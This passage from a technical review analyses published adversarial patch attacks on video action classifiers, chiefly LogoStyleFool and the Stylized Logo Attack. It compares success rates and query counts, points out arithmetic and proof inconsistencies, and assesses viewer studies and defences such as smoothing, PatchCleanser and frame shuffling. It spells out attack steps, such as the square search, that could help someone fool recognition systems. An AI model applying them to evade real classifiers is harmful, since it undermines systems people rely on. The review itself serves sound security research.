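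Before the pixel changes, the stylised logos have no clear advantage over plain white text. In the same four comparisons, the targeted comment attack succeeded on 14% to 21% of the clips, while the logos succeeded on 6% to 18%. The comparison favours the comments, which covered more of the picture (6.1% to 8.2%) and used about ten times as many queries. Still, the results suggest that most of LogoStyleFool's lead in targeted attacks comes from the pixel changes.

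In targeted attacks on C3D, the unclipped version succeeded more often than the clipped version, reaching 58% with UCF-101 and 73% with HMDB-51. On I3D it succeeded less often, at 31% and 64%. Removing a restriction should not weaken an attack, so the lower rates on I3D are probably due to chance in the search.

The query averages include only successful attacks. On C3D with UCF-101, 51% of the targeted attacks failed. If every failed attack used the full 300,000 queries, the average over all clips would be about 166,000, more than six times the average in the table.

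A targeted attack succeeds more often and needs fewer queries when its patch doesn't have to look like a logo. Cao and colleagues also adapted *Sparse-RS*, the random search over coloured squares, and gave it the same occluded area. It succeeded on 76% of clips with an average of 4,273 queries, which they describe as better than their own results. This comparison must refer to targeted attacks, because LogoStyleFool's untargeted success rates are all above 90%. The same random search rarely reached the target label in the label-only test by Jiang and colleagues, so it seems to depend heavily on access to the score.

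Heatmaps of the classifier's decisions show that the important regions often move from the action to the logo, but in some examples they move to parts of the picture that the logo doesn't touch. Cao and colleagues explain that the attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the classifier may have little confidence in the wrong label.

### Removing one part at a time

Cao and colleagues also ran altered versions of the attack on C3D with UCF-101. Rates in brackets are those before the pixel changes.

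| Version | Targeted | Queries | Untargeted | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, clipped | 49% (9%) | 26,382 | 97% (81%) | 3,309 |
| Full attack, unclipped | 58% (8%) | 26,003 | 98% (79%) | 3,463 |
| No area penalty | 55% (17%) | 24,554 | 98% (91%) | 538 |
| No corner penalty | 53% (19%) | 29,086 | 97% (93%) | 505 or 806 |
| Random style images | 29% (5%) | 42,250 | 96% (80%) | 1,195 |
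| Style images started from one colour | 32% (7%) | 46,184 | 82% (74%) | 6,908 |
| One pass of pixel changes | 27% (12%) | 13,957 | 97% (76%) | 859 |

The reported query counts for untargeted attacks without a corner penalty are inconsistent. The stages average 1.2, 192.4 and 612.6 queries, which add up to 806.2, but the stated total is 505.2. The early version of the paper has the same mismatch. The stated total would be correct if the pixel-change stage averaged 311.6 queries, so the 612.6 reported for that stage may be the error.

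It is also unclear whether the altered versions should be compared with the clipped or the unclipped full attack. Cao and colleagues write that the fooling rate improves a little without the penalties. For targeted attacks, this is true only relative to the clipped attack. But the average logo areas they use as a baseline, 646.7 and 733.3 pixels, match the occluded areas of the unclipped attack. Compared with the unclipped attack, removing either penalty lowers the targeted fooling rate by a few points.

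The penalties have a clearer effect before the pixel changes. Without the penalties, about twice as many targeted attacks succeed at that point, and untargeted success rises from about 80% to more than 90%. Part of the untargeted increase could be chance, because untargeted success before the pixel changes also differed between two versions with the same earlier stages. It was 76% in the version that limited the pixel changes to one pass and 90% in the version that altered one point in every frame at once.

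When Cao and colleagues removed the penalties, logo size changed more than position. Without the area penalty, the average logo in successful targeted attacks grew from 647 to 977 pixels, close to the maximum of 1,024. If the policy network had picked scales at random, the average would have been 781 to 792 pixels, depending on whether it weighted each size by its number of positions, so larger logos were evidently more effective against the classifier.

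Removing the corner penalty raised the logos' average distance from the nearest corner from 13.6 to 37.1 pixels in targeted attacks and from 11.7 to 35.2 in untargeted ones. Randomly placed logos would average 31 to 34 pixels, depending on their size, so the unpenalised logos were only slightly closer to the centre than random ones. The best position may vary from clip to clip, or the search may be too short to find it.

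Random style images hardly change the untargeted fooling rate, as expected, because the ordinary style images are also nearly random in that case. In targeted attacks, random style images lower the final rate from 49% or 58% to 29%, but the rate before the pixel changes falls only from 8% or 9% to 5%. An optimised style may bring a clip closer to the target label without changing the decision, making it easier for the pixel changes to reach that label.

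The drop in total untargeted queries from 3,309 to 1,195 is harder to explain, because random style images save only a few queries in the first stage. In the tuning tests on 20 clips, the full attack needed only 1,189 to 1,588 queries at the chosen settings. A few difficult clips could explain why it averaged 3,309 in the main test. With about 100 successful attacks, a single one that takes 200,000 queries raises the average by about 2,000. The savings from dropping the penalties are therefore probably smaller than the table's figures.

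The tuning tests are weak evidence because each clip accounts for five percentage points. Targeted success was 40% with one style image, 55% with five and 40% with nine. With 10 to 120 logos, it varied between 40% and 55% without a steady trend. The pattern for step size is more convincing. A step of 0.05 succeeded on 20% of the clips and a step of 0.2 on 50%. The smaller step also needed almost nine times as many queries for the pixel changes in untargeted attacks.

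### Does the limit on pixel changes hold?

Cao and colleagues give a mathematical limit on how much LogoS-DCT can change the logo, and argue that it guarantees a natural appearance. The limit builds on one by Guo and colleagues. The DCT waves are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular. Length here is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared values. If each of K steps adds or subtracts a different wave times η, Pythagoras' theorem gives

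$$\lVert\delta_K\rVert_2 \le \eta\sqrt{K}$$

With η = 0.2, 10,000 steps can produce a change of length 20 at most. Cao and colleagues multiply this limit by a factor for the logo's area:

$$\lVert M \odot \delta_K\rVert_2 \le \eta\,\rho\sqrt{K}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{\text{logo area}}{\text{frame area}}}$$

They also cap K at the number of colour values in the video, which is 602,112 here and more than the query limit allows. For the average targeted logo, ρ is 0.227, so the limit after 10,000 steps falls from 20 to 4.5.

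Their proof derives the limit without ρ, then inserts the factor on the grounds that the mask contains only zeros and ones. But such a mask only guarantees that removing the part of the change outside it doesn't make the change longer, not that the length shrinks by the factor ρ.

The factor is correct as an average over all waves, because the squared values of all the waves in a complete set add up to 1 at any pixel. The squared lengths of the waves inside the logo therefore add up to the number of logo pixels, and dividing this total by the number of waves gives ρ².

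Individual waves can exceed this average. For example, one wave completes half a cycle across the width of a 112 × 112 frame and half a cycle down its height, and is strongest in the corners and close to zero in the middle. A full-size logo in the corner has ρ = 0.286, but the part of this wave inside it has length 0.441. After one step, the change in the logo has length 0.2 × 0.441 = 0.088, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.057. With the same logo in the centre, the part inside it would have length 0.037, far below the average.

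Cao and colleagues define their transform on the flattened video instead of on single frames, so their waves may have different shapes, but the proof has the same gap. Averages don't bound a sum of many waves either, because the waves are no longer perpendicular once the mask cuts them, and waves that cancel outside the logo can reinforce each other inside it.

The reported results also conflict with the limit. In the unclipped targeted attacks, the average distance between the clip before and after the pixel changes was 10.89. With ρ = 0.227, the formula requires at least about 57,500 steps to reach this distance. The attack on C3D with UCF-101 averaged 26,003 queries, and each step takes at least one query, so the limit would be at most 7.3. The highest limit calculated this way among the four targeted experiments is 8.2, for I3D on UCF-101.

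Without ρ, 26,003 steps could produce a change of up to 32, so the reported distance easily fits the original limit. It could also fit the stricter limit if the average includes failed attacks, which may have used up to 300,000 queries. Cao and colleagues don't specify which clips they averaged.

The clipped version has a similar stated limit on the largest change to any single value, 0.1 × ρ√K. After 10,000 steps this limit is 2.3, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The clipping itself sets a much tighter limit because it keeps every change within 0.1, or about 25 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale.

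A distance of 10.89 is fairly small when spread over the whole logo. The average targeted logo has about 31,000 colour values across 16 frames, so the typical change per value is about 0.06, or 16 steps out of 255. That could be visible as grain on a logo with flat colours. The average distance in untargeted attacks was only 1.17, but about four in five of these attacks succeeded before the pixel-changing stage. If the average counts those clips as zero, the average for the remaining logos was about five times 1.17. Tang and colleagues later replaced this stage with a search that changes square blocks of pixels.

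## A faster logo search and tests with viewers

The Stylized Logo Attack (SLA), by Tang and colleagues, is a faster successor to LogoStyleFool and shares some of its authors. It has the same three stages: it builds style images, uses a policy network to select the logo and its placement, and then changes pixels inside the logo. The second stage is nearly unchanged and keeps the penalties for size and for distance from the corner. In the other two stages, SLA changes square blocks of pixels, whereas LogoStyleFool changed single colour values in the style image and added wave patterns to the logo.

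Tang and colleagues released the first version on 22 August 2024 and later added a fourth dataset, Kinetics-700, and a test of logo placement. The publication list of Cao, the second author, has news up to November 2025 but includes neither version, so the attack had probably not appeared in a journal or at a conference by then.

### One step of the square search

For a style image W pixels wide and H pixels high, the side of the square is

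$$h = \mathrm{round}\bigl(\sqrt{\alpha W H}\bigr)$$

where α is the share of the image that the square should cover. Suppose the style image is 32 × 32 pixels and α is 0.05. The square should then cover about 51 pixels, and the square root of 51.2 is 7.2, so h is 7. One step of a targeted attack works like this:

1. Pick a random position for the 7 × 7 square. Its upper left corner can lie in any row and column from 0 to 25.
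2. Add a fixed amount to every colour value in the square, enlarge the image to the size of the video and query the classifier.
3. If the target label's score rises, keep the change.
4. Otherwise, subtract the same amount from the original square and query again. Keep this change if the score rises, and restore the square if it doesn't.

If the score starts at 0.010, falls to 0.008 with the addition and rises to 0.013 with the subtraction, the search keeps the subtraction after two queries. If the addition had raised the score to 0.011, the search would have kept it without trying the subtraction, even if subtracting would have helped more.

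Each query in this example tests a change to 147 colour values at once (49 pixels in three channels), while LogoStyleFool's search changes one. As the search goes on, α falls in steps and the square shrinks, reaching 4 × 4 pixels at α = 0.0125, so the search makes broad changes first and finer ones later.

In a tuning test on 20 clips, a targeted attack with five style images took an average of 1,556 queries, compared with 2,487 in the corresponding test of LogoStyleFool. The two tests used different clips, so the comparison is rough.

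The last stage runs the same search inside the logo, usually for many rounds. Tang and colleagues say that it is faster because each round changes a larger region. LogoStyleFool spreads each wave over the whole frame and then discards everything outside the logo, which leaves a change with an average length of about 0.2 × 0.227 = 0.045. If SLA adds its step of 0.2 directly to each value, a 7 × 7 square changes one frame by 0.2 × √147 ≈ 2.4, more than 50 times as much. But the blocks may be visible, and Tang and colleagues concede that they can make the logo look irregular.

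### Targeted attacks

Tang and colleagues attacked 100 clips from each dataset and reran LogoStyleFool for comparison. They also ran a video version of *Sparse-RS*, the random search over coloured squares, with a patch that always covers 4.98% of the picture.

| Dataset and classifier | SLA | Queries | Occluded area | LogoStyleFool | Queries | *Sparse-RS* | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
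| UCF-101, C3D | 65% | 9,288 | 4.88% | 44% | 22,994 | 57% | 14,013 |
| UCF-101, I3D | 55% | 10,444 | 5.34% | 37% | 20,316 | 53% | 13,961 |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 76% | 7,124 | 5.01% | 46% | 18,201 | 71% | 11,045 |
| HMDB-51, I3D | 66% | 11,510 | 6.08% | 43% | 20,613 | 74% | 8,217 |
| Kinetics-400, C3D | 39% | 17,641 | 4.42% | 22% | 21,093 | 59% | 14,971 |
| Kinetics-400, I3D | 33% | 10,922 | 3.77% | 20% | 23,603 | 31% | 22,724 |

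SLA beats LogoStyleFool in every row, by 13 to 30 percentage points, and uses 16% to 61% fewer queries. Nearly all of the reduction in queries comes from the last stage, which changes pixels. On C3D with UCF-101, this stage took 18,870 queries in LogoStyleFool and 5,842 in SLA, which accounts for 95% of the difference in the total.

The reduction in queries looks smaller if failed attacks count too. Assuming that the averages include only successful attacks and that every failed attack used the full 300,000 queries, the average over all clips would be about 178,000 for LogoStyleFool and 111,000 for SLA. The reduction would then be 38% instead of 60%, and most of it would come from SLA failing less often.

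The new style images make little difference on their own. Before the pixel changes, SLA reached the target label on 5% to 14% of clips, one to three percentage points more than LogoStyleFool in each comparison. Plain scrolling comments, which have no pixel-changing stage, reached it on 3% to 25%. On HMDB-51 with C3D, the comments succeeded on 25% of clips and SLA's logos on 14% before the pixel changes, though the comments covered more of the picture.

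SLA does worst on Kinetics-400. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's larger and finer set of labels, which makes any one target harder to reach. But while SLA's success rate against C3D dropped from 65% on UCF-101 to 39% on Kinetics-400, *Sparse-RS* succeeded slightly more often on Kinetics-400, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. Smaller logos may have contributed. SLA's logos covered an average of 4.42% of the frame on C3D, less than a 24 × 24 logo covers in a 112 × 112 frame, so at least some of them were smaller than any that LogoStyleFool's original settings allowed.

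I3D's input is also larger on Kinetics-400, at 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels. That is about 4.8 million colour values, eight times as many as on the other datasets.

### Coloured squares as a rival

*Sparse-RS* does better than SLA in two rows of the table, by 8 points on I3D with HMDB-51 and by 20 on C3D with Kinetics-400. In the other four rows, it is 2 to 8 points behind, which could be chance on 100 clips, but it also needs more queries than SLA.

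The settings also seem to matter a lot. When Cao and colleagues ran their own version of *Sparse-RS*, it succeeded on 76% of clips with 4,273 queries. That is better than SLA's result on C3D with UCF-101, so SLA may not have an advantage over *Sparse-RS* there.

Untargeted attacks leave less room for improvement:

| Dataset and classifier | SLA | Queries | Occluded area | LogoStyleFool | Queries | *Sparse-RS* | Queries |
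|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 96% | 3,314 | 5.24% | 94% | 4,662 | 98% | 214 |
| UCF-101, I3D | 97% | 3,090 | 5.39% | 95% | 3,955 | 88% | 934 |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 98% | 1,624 | 5.59% | 96% | 3,397 | 97% | 764 |
| HMDB-51, I3D | 100% | 625 | 5.17% | 94% | 850 | 92% | 2,011 |
| Kinetics-400, C3D | 97% | 1,552 | 6.18% | 91% | 1,825 | 64% | 198 |
| Kinetics-400, I3D | 95% | 3,680 | 5.82% | 83% | 4,422 | 79% | 4,531 |

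The 64% success rate of the untargeted *Sparse-RS* attack on C3D with Kinetics-400 is suspiciously low. The targeted attack, which is much harder, succeeded on 59% of the clips after an average of about 15,000 queries. Successful untargeted attacks took only 198 queries on average, so a limit of 300,000 should have been ample for the remaining 36% of clips. Perhaps the untargeted search stopped early or got stuck.

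SLA's main advantage over *Sparse-RS* is supposed to be its appearance, since a logo is more familiar than a block of bright squares. Measurements of temporal inconsistency give this some support. Against C3D on Kinetics-400, SLA scores 5.01 in targeted attacks and 4.33 in untargeted ones, compared with 7.75 and 11.56 for *Sparse-RS*. On UCF-101 the targeted scores are much closer, at 4.38 for SLA and 4.98 for *Sparse-RS*. LogoStyleFool scores 3.76 there, so SLA's faster search may have made its videos less consistent over time.

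Image similarity scores are also better for the logo, including on Kinetics-700. In untargeted attacks on that dataset, SLA had an SSIM of 0.846 for C3D and 0.856 for I3D, compared with 0.746 and 0.753 for *Sparse-RS*. Watermarks scored slightly higher than SLA on C3D and slightly lower on I3D.

But these SSIM scores seem too low for such small patches. SSIM compares the images in small windows, commonly 11 × 11 pixels, and a window with no patch pixels should score 1. In a 112 × 112 frame, a 26 × 26 logo touches at most 1,296 of the 10,404 windows, or 12.5%. Even if all of these scored zero, the frame would score 0.875, but SLA's average for untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101 is 0.829. Something outside the logo, such as video compression, probably also lowered the scores, so they are a poor measure of how visible the logo is.

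### What style, size and position contribute

Tang and colleagues ran altered versions of SLA on C3D with UCF-101. Rates in brackets are those before the pixel changes.

| Version | Targeted | Queries | Untargeted | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 65% (11%) | 9,288 | 96% (80%) | 3,314 |
| Random style images | 31% (6%) | 15,972 | 92% (74%) | 2,738 |
| Style images started from one colour | 36% (6%) | 13,969 | 87% (72%) | 5,652 |
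| Style images started from vertical stripes | 49% (9%) | 13,411 | 94% (86%) | 3,003 |
| No size penalty | 58% (9%) | 11,936 | 90% (82%) | 4,223 |
| No corner penalty | 62% (11%) | 10,808 | 90% (80%) | 4,116 |
| Random step directions | 57% (7%) | 12,870 | 91% (82%) | 4,322 |

Style matters most in targeted attacks. Random style images cut the success rate by more than half, but they lowered the rate measured before the pixel search by only five points. As with LogoStyleFool, the right style seems mainly to give the pixel search a better starting point. With random styles, that search took 13,787 queries instead of 5,842.

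In untargeted attacks, choosing styles at random takes about 600 fewer queries, but the attack succeeds on four fewer clips out of 100. Tang and colleagues suggest random styles as an improved version for untargeted attacks.

The starting point for the style images also matters. Attacks on photographs often start from stripes one pixel wide, because image classifiers are sensitive to them. In targeted attacks on video, stripes did worse than random colours. Tang and colleagues suspect that video's extra dimension is the reason, but they don't test this. Starting from a single colour did even worse than starting from stripes.

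The last row shows a test of the square search itself, in which each pixel in a block gets its own random direction. In the full attack, the whole block moves the same way. With this change, the targeted pixel search took 55% more queries. The squares are therefore efficient partly because they change many pixels at once and partly because they move those pixels together.

In targeted attacks, removing the size penalty raised the logo's average area to 853 pixels, from the 612 that correspond to the full attack's occluded area of 4.88%. For untargeted attacks, Tang and colleagues report 657 pixels without the penalty, the same as for the full attack, so they may have printed the baseline by mistake. Without the corner penalty, the logo's average distance from the nearest corner rose from 8.8 to 35.4 pixels in targeted attacks and from 14.8 to 23.2 in untargeted ones.

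Success fell slightly with larger logos and with freely placed ones, although both changes should make the attack easier. The drops of three to seven clips are small enough to be chance. The disagreement with LogoStyleFool is harder to explain. Removing either penalty there roughly doubled targeted success before the pixel changes, but made no visible difference at that point in SLA. The final targeted rates change by less than ten points in both attacks, so keeping the logo small and near a corner appears to have little effect on targeted success once the pixel search has finished.

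### Do viewers find the videos natural?

Tang and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All were adult native English speakers with an approval rate of at least 95% for their past work on the site. Half rated how natural the videos looked, and the other half rated whether the logo affected the meaning.

Each test used 30 videos, ten each from UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400. Half were clean and half had an SLA logo. In the naturalness test, participants watched one video at a time, without knowing which had been attacked, and rated each from 1 ("very unnatural") to 5 ("very natural"). They received $0.80 per question.

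Attacked and clean videos scored similarly on all three datasets, with clean ones slightly ahead. On HMDB-51, however, attacked videos did better than clean ones at a score of 4. Tang and colleagues conclude that people struggle to detect the attack.

The test supports a weaker conclusion, because a viewer can see a logo clearly and still call the video natural, as many real videos have logos. That may be enough for an attacker, but it doesn't show that viewers fail to notice the patch. The clips may also have limited how far the scores could differ. In the survey that compared STDE with LocalStyleFool, viewers gave unaltered videos only 3.60 out of 5 for naturalness. If clean clips already look somewhat unnatural, there is less room for a logo to lower the score.

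The sample of videos is also small. If the clean and attacked videos were evenly divided among the datasets, each dataset's result rests on five attacked clips. Fifty people rating the same five clips give a precise average for those clips, but that average may not hold for other clips if these five are unusual. Tang and colleagues present the scores as curves, without averages or confidence intervals.

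In the test of meaning, participants saw the clean and attacked versions of a video side by side and knew which was which. They rated the logo's effect on the meaning from 1 ("very impactful") to 5 ("very unimpactful"). They received $1.20 per question because each question had two videos to watch. More than half of the ratings on every dataset, and more than 60% on UCF-101, were "very unimpactful". Ratings of "somewhat unimpactful" or "very unimpactful" together made up more than 80% on UCF-101 and HMDB-51 and more than 70% on Kinetics-400.

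This is fairly good evidence that people still recognise the action, as one would expect when a logo covers about 5% of the picture. The side-by-side format tests only comprehension, because participants had already seen the clean version.

Neither test separates targeted from untargeted attacks. Between 80% and 96% of SLA's untargeted attacks succeed before the pixel-changing step, so most of those logos have no irregular blocks, but most successful targeted attacks need that step. If the selection contained mainly untargeted examples, the ratings may be too favourable for targeted ones. Viewers also saw no plain logos and no patches from *Sparse-RS*, so the study doesn't show whether the styling makes a logo look better or worse, or how much more natural a styled logo looks than a block of coloured squares.

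### Corner logos against centre logos

The placement test measured more directly how noticeable the logos were. Viewers rated logos in the corner as harder to notice than logos in the centre, with averages of 4.2 and 2.7. They also rated the corner logos as less disturbing, with averages of 2.1 and 3.8.

Both differences support the corner penalty. Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but gaps of 1.5 and 1.7 points are large. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference would be 0.2 points for two independent groups of 50 viewers and 0.45 for groups of ten. Chance variation between viewers therefore probably doesn't explain the gaps, although the choice of videos could still matter.

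The lack of scores for clean videos is a more serious gap. A disturbance score of 2.1 could mean that corner logos disturb people a little, or that viewers give any short, blurry clip a similar score. Clean videos would also show how often people report a logo that isn't there. Without this baseline, the test can rank the two positions but can't show that a corner logo is hard to notice.

The result may also depend on the display size, which Tang and colleagues don't report. On a typical desktop monitor, a clip 112 pixels wide measures about 3 cm at its original size. From 60 cm away, a logo near the corner would be only about one degree from the centre of the picture, close to wherever the viewer is looking. If the clip is enlarged to 30 cm wide, the same logo is about 13 degrees from the centre, where a viewer looking at the centre sees much less sharply. Enlarging the clip could therefore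 increase the advantage of the corner, but it would also make the logo's texture easier to see for anyone who looked at it.

A logo in a corner hides less of the action than one in the centre, and viewers are more used to seeing one there. Testing a logo halfway along an edge would help separate these two effects, because that position is unusual but often covers only background. SLA and LogoStyleFool both penalise it heavily, so the test would also show whether the penalty excludes useful positions without improving appearance.

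### Still logos and logos that follow an object

SLA keeps its logo in one place, as television channels do, which saves queries and keeps the picture steady. A still logo can stand out when the camera moves, so Tang and colleagues propose a logo that follows an object in the scene as an alternative.

Such a logo doesn't have to make the search much larger. A tracking program on the attacker's computer could estimate the object's path without querying the classifier. If the object moves 30 pixels to the right during the clip, a logo that starts at row 20 and column 30 ends at row 20 and column 60. The policy network would still choose only the starting row and column, as it does for scrolling comments.

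Making the logo follow an object creates other problems. The easiest object to track is often the person performing the action, so the logo would tend to stay near the part of the picture that viewers watch. That conflicts with the corner penalty and the results of the placement test. The logo would also have to change size as the object moved closer, and disappear when something passed in front of the object. Small tracking errors would make the logo shake.

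The pixel search would need changes too. Tang and colleagues say their last stage is less practical for scrolling comments because they change position from frame to frame. A moving logo poses the same problem unless the pixel changes move with it. Targeted attacks depend on the last stage for most of their success.

Temporal inconsistency could favour either a still logo or one attached to the background, depending on whether the optical flow is computed from the clean or the attacked video. Suppose the background moves five pixels to the left in each frame. If the flow comes from the clean video, warping one frame onto the next also moves a still logo by five pixels, so it no longer lines up and the score rises, while a logo attached to the background would line up. If the flow comes from the attacked video, it can show zero motion at the still logo, and the penalty largely disappears.

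## What defences do to patches of different size, position and look

A logo that viewers accept can still differ measurably from the rest of the clip. Most defences that researchers have tried on video alter the frames before classification. Each depends on a property that patches often have, such as sharp texture or a single compact region. A patch without that property can get through, and the alteration may also damage clips with no patch.

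### Smoothing sharp texture

Local gradient smoothing, which Naseer, Khan and Porikli proposed for photographs in 2019, finds areas where brightness changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. It treats these areas as likely noise and suppresses their pixel values, so that the classifier responds to them less. "Gradient" here means the change between neighbouring pixels, not the gradient a white-box attacker computes through the network.

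Comments mostly held up better than a plain white square when Chen and colleagues smoothed every frame, although on this principle text should suffer more. The strokes of a small comment are so thin that almost every pixel lies at an edge, while a square of 40 × 40 pixels has abrupt changes only along its outline, which contains 156 of its 1,600 pixels. The table gives fooling rates without and with smoothing.

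| Dataset and classifier | Comments | Comments, smoothed | Square | Square, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 90.1% | 67.9% | 73.3% | 54.2% |
| UCF-101, LRCN | 99.5% | 81.7% | 97.4% | 75.5% |
| UCF-101, I3D-Slow | 96.5% | 84.7% | 92.1% | 65.0% |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 91.2% | 70.7% | 92.2% | 59.8% |
| HMDB-51, LRCN | 99.0% | 88.3% | 96.9% | 75.5% |
| HMDB-51, I3D-Slow | 99.0% | 93.9% | 100.0% | 67.3% |

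On C3D with UCF-101, the comments led the square by 14 points under smoothing, but they led by 17 without it, so the lead does not show extra robustness. In the other five rows, the comments lost 5 to 21 points under smoothing and the square lost 21 to 33, even though the square covered far more of the picture. This may be because dimming white letters leaves darker marks in the same places, so the pattern of strokes survives, but Chen and colleagues do not test this.

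Jiang and colleagues tried smoothing against their rectangles cut from other videos, along with a defence called digital watermarking, which removes whatever it identifies as a watermark. The fooling rate of their attack, STDE, stays near 100% throughout, so the table compares average patch areas:

| Classifier, UCF-101 | Untargeted, no defence | Smoothing | Watermark removal | Targeted, no defence | Smoothing | Watermark removal |
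|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 4.06% | 2.96% | 4.00% | 18.70% | 19.00% | 18.96% |
| Non-local | 0.70% | 0.62% | 0.63% | 9.33% | 9.02% | 12.45% |
| TPN | 3.64% | 2.64% | 3.33% | 9.41% | 8.59% | 10.15% |

Untargeted attacks needed smaller patches with either defence than with none. Smoothing reduced the patch area needed by about a quarter on C3D and TPN. Jiang and colleagues attribute the smaller patches to the damage both defences do to the clean video.

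This explanation fits untargeted attacks better than targeted ones. Damage can push a clip toward some wrong label, but rarely toward the one the attacker chose. Watermark removal made targeted attacks harder on all three classifiers, and on the non-local network the patch had to be a third larger.

### Covering the patch with a mask

PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, doesn't depend on what the patch looks like. It assumes that the patch lies in one region of limited size, and it classifies the image many times with different parts covered:

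1. Cover the image with a mask at each of a fixed set of positions, and classify each masked image. The positions are close enough together that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is.
2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. If they disagree, take each masked image with a minority label and add a second mask at every position in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
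4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

If the first mask hides the patch, the remaining image is clean, so adding a second mask should not change the label. If the first mask misses the patch, at least one of the second masks will hide it and change the label.

This reasoning gives a certified defence, one that provably returns the right label for some images, whatever the patch contains. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser correctly labels 83.9% of unpatched ImageNet photographs. It guarantees the right label for 62.1% of photographs against any square patch that covers 2% of the picture.

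Larger patches require larger masks. Each mask must be at least 45 × 45 pixels, or 16% of the frame, for 36 masks in a six-by-six grid to hide a 32 × 32 logo anywhere in a 112 × 112 frame. Two such masks can hide up to 32% of the frame, and the classifier has to recognise the action from the rest. Masks sized for 2% patches would not be guaranteed to cover even a 24 × 24 logo.

This defence is otherwise well suited to a still logo, because a mask that hides the logo in one frame hides it in every frame. The guarantee for photographs therefore carries over to video if the classifier still classifies the masked video correctly.

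Scrolling comments violate the assumption of a single region. Four comments at random heights span about 71 of the 112 rows on average, and the rule against overlap spreads them further. A mask over all four would remove most of the picture, while a smaller one might hide one comment and leave three. If the remaining comments still produce the wrong label under every mask, all the labels agree at step 2 and PatchCleanser returns the wrong one.

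Movement makes patches harder to mask. A comment shifts by 15 pixels during a 16-frame clip, so a stationary mask has to be 15 pixels wider. STDE can use an unrelated rectangle in each frame, and choosing one of 36 mask positions separately for each of 16 frames gives about 8 × 10²⁴ combinations.

The defence is slow even with a single mask position per image. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) timed it at 758 minutes on the ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 8 minutes for the classifier alone. A video network needs more computation for each classification than an image network.

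### Shuffling the frames

Temporal shuffling reorders the frames before classification. Tang and colleagues describe it as a way to weaken adversarial changes that depend on consistency between frames. The defence can work only if the classifier still recognises the action when the frames are out of order, which is doubtful for pairs such as opening and closing a door.

Shuffling a video's frames does little to disrupt a still logo. If the mask M and the patch contents δ are the same in every frame, swapping the third and eleventh frames exchanges two backgrounds and leaves the logo unchanged. Tang and colleagues say their logo attack, SLA, survives shuffling because it applies the same changes in every frame. The pixel changes in LogoStyleFool differ from frame to frame, so shuffling would reorder them, but the logo's position and style would stay the same.

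Shuffling the frames would make a scrolling comment jump back and forth within a 15-pixel range instead of moving steadily. It might disrupt STDE more, because STDE's piece of a second video would play out of order and its rectangles would appear at the wrong times. Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

The attack stops as soon as the label changes, so reordering the background frames could restore the original label even if the logo stays the same.

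### Why the logo papers' averages don't add up

Both logo papers report a single rate for each attack under each defence, described as the average of its targeted and untargeted fooling rates. The undefended rates can be compared with these if they are averaged the same way. This table covers C3D with UCF-101, and the LogoStyleFool row is for the version that clips its pixel changes.

| Source and attack | No defence | Smoothing | PatchCleanser | Shuffling |
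|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues: watermark | 24% | 41% | 38% | – |
| Cao and colleagues: plain rectangle | 38.5% | 39% | 29% | – |
| Cao and colleagues: comments | 49.5% | 41% | 42% | – |
| Cao and colleagues: LogoStyleFool | 73% | 40% | 42% | – |
| Tang and colleagues: watermark | 35.5% | 34% | 41% | 58.5% |
| Tang and colleagues: plain rectangle | 42.5% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| Tang and colleagues: comments | 51% | 30% | 42.5% | 36.5% |
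| Tang and colleagues: *Sparse-RS* | 77.5% | 33% | 48.5% | 37.5% |
| Tang and colleagues: SLA | 80.5% | 52.5% | 55.5% | 57% |

The defences appear to weaken both logo attacks considerably. Smoothing lowers LogoStyleFool's average from 73% to 40% and SLA's from 80.5% to 52.5%.

But in the experiments by Cao and colleagues, smoothing raises the watermark attack's average success rate from 24% to 41%. That average combines the targeted and untargeted rates. Without a defence, the attack produced the target label on 2% of clips and any wrong label on 46%. If the targeted rate stayed at 2%, the untargeted rate under smoothing must have been 80%. In that case, smoothing itself probably caused many of the additional errors. PatchCleanser also raises the watermark attack's average, and both increases also appear on I3D and on HMDB-51.

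The smoothed rates on C3D with UCF-101 are also suspiciously similar. All five attacks that Cao and colleagues tested, including the unclipped version of LogoStyleFool, have rates between 39% and 41%, although their undefended averages range from 24% to 78%. Since such different patches produce nearly the same rate, the result probably depends more on the defence or the way of counting than on the patch.

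Damage from the defence can't explain all of the watermark's success under shuffling. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the watermark's targeted and untargeted rates average 58.5% with shuffling, so they add up to 117%. The untargeted rate can't exceed 100%, so the targeted rate must be at least 17%, compared with 2% without a defence. In five of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, the targeted rate must be at least 16% to 20%, up from 2% to 4%. If shuffling merely caused errors, they would be spread over all the wrong labels, and few would match the target.

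LogoStyleFool's results have a similar discrepancy. Cao and colleagues call their comparison "not entirely fair", because the competing attacks have no pixel-changing stage to make their patches rougher. They report that without this stage, LogoStyleFool's average success rate against the defences is over 58%, and over 66% in untargeted attacks. Taken at face value, these figures mean the targeted rate would be about 50%. But even with no defence, only 5% to 18% of targeted attacks succeed before the pixel changes.

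The defended tests therefore probably count success differently. They may count any wrong label as a success in a targeted attack, or they may report the share of previously successful attacks that still work. Either way, the defended rates aren't comparable with the undefended ones, and SLA's drop from 80.5% to 52.5% doesn't measure how much protection smoothing gives.

Comparing attacks under the same defence is somewhat safer. SLA and *Sparse-RS* cover similar areas, and without a defence their averages differ by at most 9 points in any of the six combinations. With smoothing, SLA leads by 10.5 to 28 points. With PatchCleanser, which doesn't depend on texture, its lead is smaller in every combination. This supports Tang and colleagues' explanation that the bright squares of *Sparse-RS* contain more of the abrupt changes that smoothing suppresses. SLA's logos also lie near the corners,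 so their position may contribute.

### Accuracy without a patch

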